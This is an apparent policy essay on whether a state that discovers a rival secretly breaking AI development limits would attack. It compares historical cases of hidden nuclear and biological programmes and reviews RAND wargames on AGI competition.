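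New construction has added to the uncertainty. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. In late November, Albright's institute reported unusually fast building at another fortified site, inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose, according to the Arabic edition of Asharq Al-Awsat. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Harvard policy brief, warns that attacks can drive a weapons programme underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

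Iran's retaliation was also more severe in the second campaign than in the first. After the American strikes of June 2025, Iran warned Washington before firing missiles at a US base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed. In 2026 it severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Its drones also struck a working nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, according to the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*. A government that had used the first campaign to predict the harm from the second would have greatly underestimated it.

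The war has not produced new terms either. American intelligence analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In November, Iran, China and Russia jointly tied the return of inspectors to an end to the fighting and credible guarantees against further attacks. If the United States and Israel could not impose inspections on a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons, the discovering state has little reason to think it could impose them on its rival with a limited attack.

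### How AI differs from enriched uranium

Destroying half of a uranium stockpile halves the number of bombs a state can make from it, but destroying half the copies of a model has no effect on what the model can do. A surviving model could also help the violator design new chips, write better training software and plan a better-hidden data centre, whereas enriched uranium cannot help anyone build centrifuges. The violator might therefore restart faster than Iraq did, especially if it still had enough chips to run the model at scale.

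In other respects an AI programme is more exposed to attack than a uranium enrichment programme. A site with 100,000 advanced chips might need about 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and has to get rid of the heat. Centrifuge plants use far less power and fit more easily under a mountain, as Fordow does. Iran also made its own centrifuges, while only a handful of factories in the world can make the most advanced AI chips. An attacker could cause a long delay by cutting off the violator's supply of new chips, but those factories also supply much of the world economy, possibly including the attacker's.

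A lead in AI also loses value if the violator stands still. A model that is eighteen months ahead today gives no advantage once the other state has caught up, whereas uranium enriched to 60% will be just as useful for a bomb in ten years. This is the best argument for attacking, and none of the nuclear cases tests it. The United States had nuclear weapons long before it attacked Iran, and Israel is widely believed to have had them before 1981, so neither was trying to catch up with its target. They could benefit from each delay without building anything during it. The discovering state would need its attack to hold the violator back for about eighteen months while its own data centres kept running. The violator could strike those data centres and would have nuclear weapons in reserve.

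## What governments have done on finding hidden weapons programmes

Governments have often learned late that a rival was arming. In most well-documented cases they did not attack, even when the rival had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In Fearon's model, war occurs when a large shift in power is still to come and the expected losses from fighting are small compared with what is at stake, so the most informative cases are those in which both conditions seemed to hold. The Soviet Union broke no agreement by testing a nuclear weapon in 1949, nor did China in 1964, but the United States faced much the same choice as a government that discovers a breach.

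| Case | What the other side found | Further growth in the rival's power | How the rival could retaliate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1935–36 | A banned air force, then troops in the Rhineland | Very large | With a still weak army | Protest, a naval agreement, acquiescence |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | A nuclear test, years earlier than expected | Very large | By invading Western Europe | A larger arms build-up |
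| China, 1961–64 | Preparations for a nuclear test | Large | With conventional forces in Asia | Acquiescence, after studying an attack |
| Soviet Union, 1989 | A huge biological weapons programme | Small beside its nuclear arsenal | With nuclear weapons | Private pressure, then joint inspections |
| North Korea, 2002 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment | Large | By shelling Seoul | An end to fuel aid, then talks |
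| North Korea, 2006 | A first nuclear test | Large | By shelling Seoul | Sanctions, then a new bargain |
| Russia, 2014–19 | A banned missile | Small | With nuclear weapons | Protest, then withdrawal and matching |

### Germany in the 1930s

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. German officers evaded the limits from the start, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and Allied inspectors reported many breaches before they left in 1927. In March 1935 Hitler stopped hiding the programme and announced an air force and conscription. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned this in April, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% the size of its own. Germany was already ignoring the Versailles naval limit, and Britain hoped it would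 keep to this looser one.

The treaty also barred German troops from the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest France. Hitler sent a fairly small force there in March 1936. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone, who teaches at the US Military Academy, says that France was willing to drive the Germans back across the Rhine if Britain gave at least political support, and that Britain refused. Many historians doubt that France would have acted even with British support, because its generals greatly overestimated the German force and had no plan for a quick, limited operation.

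By Fearon's argument, this was a good moment to fight, because Germany was still weak but growing stronger fast, and Hitler had just broken another promise. But British leaders did not know what Hitler would do next, and Silverstone concludes from the documents that they expected attacking Germany to guarantee another great war. Britain could also wait more easily than France because it was farther from Germany.

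Silverstone thinks the British reasoning had merit, and he rejects the common claim that Britain missed an excellent chance to prevent the Second World War. He describes a paradox in which a preventive attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker facing a more hostile rival that wants revenge. Suppose Britain would have lost 30 units in a war in 1936 and 60 in a later war against a stronger Germany. If fighting in 1936 had permanently ended the German threat, it would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of a later war without it was above 50%. But if a defeated Germany still had a 30% chance of recovering and starting the later war, Britain's average loss from fighting in 1936 would have been 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 48 units. Fighting in 1936 would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of a later war without it was above 80%.

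Silverstone looked at cases going back to ancient Greece and found only two preventive attacks that did not lead to escalating violence against the attacker: Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's 2007 raid on Syria. This doesn't prove that the attacks caused the later violence, because states tend to attack rivals they already expect to fight again. Britain's restraint in 1936 also did not prevent the war it feared, which came three and a half years later against a much stronger Germany.

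### American debates about attacking the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The United States had well over 100 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had almost none, but NSC-68, an American planning paper, projected that the Soviets would have about 200 by 1954. Few governments have had such a clear forecast that a rival would soon be far more dangerous.

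Fuhrmann notes that some influential Americans did call for a preventive attack in the following years. When Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly suggested starting a war in August 1950, the Truman administration disowned the idea. NSC-68 rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly because it probably wouldn't work. It predicted that the Soviet government would survive the bombing and that its army could then overrun most of Europe and Asia. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 about the endless expense of deterrence, but his formal policy eventually ruled out preventive war too.

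The United States outbuilt the Soviet Union instead of attacking it. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and military spending roughly tripled after war broke out in Korea. This was easier than what a state would have to do after discovering cheating on AI limits late, because the United States was already ahead and only had to stay there. The case still counts against the simplest version of preventive war theory, since the United States declined to fight when its advantage was greatest.

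China's programme brought the United States closer to an attack. President Kennedy's options included tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese facilities and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, according to Fuhrmann. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or tolerate action against China, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb the following month.

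Fuhrmann attributes this restraint partly to the expected military consequences. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark puts more weight on what each president believed before he took office. She finds in archival research, summarised by Carnegie Endowment (2018), that Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and therefore seriously considered force, while Johnson was more confident that the United States could manage a nuclear-armed China and dropped the same options. She extends the argument to later American presidents and Israeli prime ministers in *All Options on the Table*.

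Whitlark's comparison is persuasive because Kennedy and Johnson faced nearly the same Chinese programme within a few years of each other. But Kennedy died eleven months before the test and never had to make the final decision, while Johnson was about to face an election. If she is right, a violator could not predict the response to its cheating from the balance of power alone. The government that signs an AI treaty may have left office by the time anyone discovers a breach, and its successor may hold different beliefs about what a rival's lead would mean.

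During border clashes in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. The Soviet Union did not attack, and China agreed to border talks that autumn. Fuhrmann uses this case to challenge the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states hard to imagine. However, China's arsenal was small and probably could not reach Moscow, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a violator with hundreds of long-range missiles.

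### North Korea

In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea, which had broken its nuclear commitments. International inspectors had found irregularities at North Korean plants, and the country had threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Clinton's most senior security officials met twice to consider strikes, and his defence secretary, William Perry, argued strongly for them, according to Silverstone in the Carnegie Council interview. Clinton decided against strikes. American commanders had estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months.

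In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was also secretly trying to enrich uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so.

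The United States and its partners stopped the fuel deliveries within weeks. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced that it was leaving the treaty. Washington's response to the uranium programme had removed the limits on the plutonium programme, which was much closer to producing a weapon because North Korea already had spent fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The uranium programme was probably years from producing one, and by 2007 American intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that it was continuing.

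A state that discovers a hidden data centre could make the same mistake by ending the whole treaty in protest. It would then lose its inspectors at the violator's declared sites, where most of the violator's chips might be. It could instead suspend only some of its own obligations and keep the inspections, although voters might see that as weakness.

A few months before North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, Perry and Ashton Carter, who had worked under him at the Pentagon, publicly urged the Bush administration to destroy a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad. The administration did not do so. After the test it obtained UN sanctions, and in February 2007 it agreed to supply more fuel if North Korea shut down the same reactor it had frozen in 1994. The deal had collapsed by 2009. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant,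 so the suspicions of 2002 had some basis even if the evidence at the time was weak.

The remaining shift in power was large on both occasions, and the United States was far stronger than North Korea. The United States held back mainly because North Korea could do terrible damage to South Korea even without nuclear weapons. The new bargains slowed the programme for a time but did not stop North Korea from building a nuclear arsenal.

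### Cheating by a nuclear power

The Soviet Union and later Russia each broke an arms agreement while holding enough nuclear weapons to destroy the country that caught it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme under civilian cover, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the scale of the work.

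British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and US President George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, apparently because they did not want to weaken him while negotiating the end of the Cold War. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The United States, Britain and Russia then set up what Roberts calls a trilateral process to bring Russia into full compliance. Inspectors visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s.

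When the United States found the Soviet biological weapons programme, it did not resume making such weapons itself, which it had given up in 1969. Its nuclear forces could already deter a Soviet biological attack, so matching the programme would have added little. Roberts explains that Cold War governments learned to separate cheating that mattered militarily from cheating that only cast doubt on Soviet honesty. By that standard, a biological programme involving tens of thousands of people changed the balance of power less than a modest increase in missiles would have.

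The Soviet biological weapons programme was only partly dismantled, for reasons that would also apply to model weights. Nobody could prove that Russia had destroyed every stock of bacteria, and its scientists kept their knowledge. American programmes paid some of them to do civilian research and helped dismantle a large anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. But much of this cooperation came after the Soviet state had collapsed and its successors needed money. A state caught breaking AI limits at the height of its power would have much less reason to cooperate.

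Earlier accusations had made it harder to act on biological cheating. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxin weapons, known as yellow rain, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts writes that some concluded they could not trust American evidence, and that disputing it may have been more convenient for them than helping to punish anyone. A state that discovered cheating on AI limits could meet the same response if its case rested on satellite photographs and intercepted messages.

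Russia later breached the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia tested a missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at shorter range from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. A violator of AI limits could try something similar by splitting one forbidden training run into several that each stayed below the cap.

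The tests began in the late 2000s, and the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia denied it and later said the missile's range was just under the limit. In October 2018 the American ambassador to NATO seemed to say that the United States might "take out" the missiles, but she clarified the same day that she did not mean a preemptive strike. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile about two weeks later.

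The United States responded by matching Russia's move, but took five years after its public accusation to withdraw from the treaty. The delay did little harm because Russia already had other missiles that could hit Europe. Against an AI lead that compounds, a five-year delay would be far too slow.

### What predicts an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It found that three factors made this more likely: the two states had fought each other before, the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and the two had divergent foreign policy interests. All three make a rival's bomb look more threatening.

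In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the part of Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis that covers previous fighting, using the original data and code. They got the same estimate, 2.84, with a standard error of about 1. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be zero, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8. The rerun confirmed the calculation but did not test whether the result would hold with different cases or variables.

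Of the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two in peacetime, both by Israel. Most of the others came during wars that had already begun. Counts depend heavily on what they include. A Lawfare article identifies 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, and assassination was the most common method. Seven of them came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. If governments often choose covert attacks, a list of air raids understates how willing they are to use force and overstates how often they use it openly.

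In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps also predicted that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, largely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but by then Israel and Iran had exchanged missile attacks in April and October 2024. The forecast looks wrong, but under their theory those exchanges would have made an attack more likely.

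Their most surprising finding is that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attacks. Individual cases suggest otherwise. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann reports that fear of condemnation was one reason India held back. Pakistan had considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in return. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. George W. Bush declined Israel's 2007 request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", although he thought the raid itself would be easy.

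These accounts may be compatible. A study that counts attacks and serious plans together can find that the risk of retaliation has little effect on whether a government considers force, even if that risk decides whether the government goes ahead. Leaders may also cite the likely consequences of an attack to explain a decision they made for other reasons. In either case, a state that discovered a hidden AI programme would probably draw up plans to attack it, and having those plans would not mean that it intended to use them.

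If the United States discovered a Chinese breach, all three factors in the 2010 study would be present, since the two countries fought each other in Korea. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation does not directly apply to an attack on a state that could respond with hundreds of warheads.

### Cases missing from the record

A state that expects an attack may decide not to cheat, and the historical record of cheating will then omit its case. Suppose 100 governments are considering cheating, and 80 of them face a rival that would attack on discovering it. If the threat deters 60 of those 80, and the other 40 governments all cheat and get caught, the record will contain 40 cases of cheating and 20 attacks. Anyone estimating from that record would conclude that half of all rivals would attack, when the true figure is 80%. The rarity of attacks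 in the past could therefore be partly due to successful deterrence.

Other gaps make attacks look more common than they are. Bombing is hard to hide, but a government that finds a violation and tolerates it may never tell anyone. Thatcher and Bush kept quiet about the Soviet biological programme for years, and outsiders might know little about it today if the Soviet Union had survived. Attackers also choose their targets. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel bombed them and that neither was close to a weapon, which made a raid unusually attractive.

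Hardly any case combines a nuclear-armed rival with a large shift in the balance of power still to come. The Soviet biological programme and the Russian missile involved nuclear powers but barely changed the balance. Germany in 1936 was quickly growing stronger but had no nuclear weapons. The nearest match is the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs and was building many more. The United States did not attack, but it was far ahead and could keep its lead without fighting. A state that discovered cheating on AI limits late would be behind, so American restraint is only weak evidence that it would hold back.

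### Exercises about advanced AI

There is no past case of a breached AI treaty, so researchers have asked people to imagine similar crises. RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which players act as senior American officials and advise the president. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

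Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their views on how long the advantage would last also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI development but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

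"More aggressive" doesn't necessarily mean a military attack, and Predd and colleagues do not present the results as a measure of how often players would choose one. The scenario also differs from late discovery because China's programme had only just begun and broke no treaty, and an American company seemed to be ahead. Like a state that discovers cheating, though, the players had to judge technical claims they could not check. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether an AGI lead would last.

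The series has also covered other kinds of crisis, described in two reports titled *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions about an AI-generated virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts taking part in total. Each exercise takes two hours. Girven of RAND says the aim is to prepare for such crises rather than predict them.

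The link between belief and aggression in Two Moonshots fits Whitlark's account of Kennedy and Johnson, but it is weaker evidence than hers. The players brought their own beliefs to the game, so those who already favoured a hard line towards China may have been more inclined to think that AGI would be decisive. Researchers could test whether the belief itself causes aggression by telling some groups, at random, that the lead would last and others that it would fade. Six groups would be too few to learn much. Even the clearest possible result, in which all three groups told that the lead would last chose force and the other three did not, would occur by chance one time in twenty if three of the six were going to choose force anyway.

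A longer exercise with more groups would leave out the deaths, the damaged careers and the months of argument that come with a real decision. The players also only make recommendations, which a leader can reject, as Clinton did in 1994 when his defence secretary recommended strikes on North Korea.
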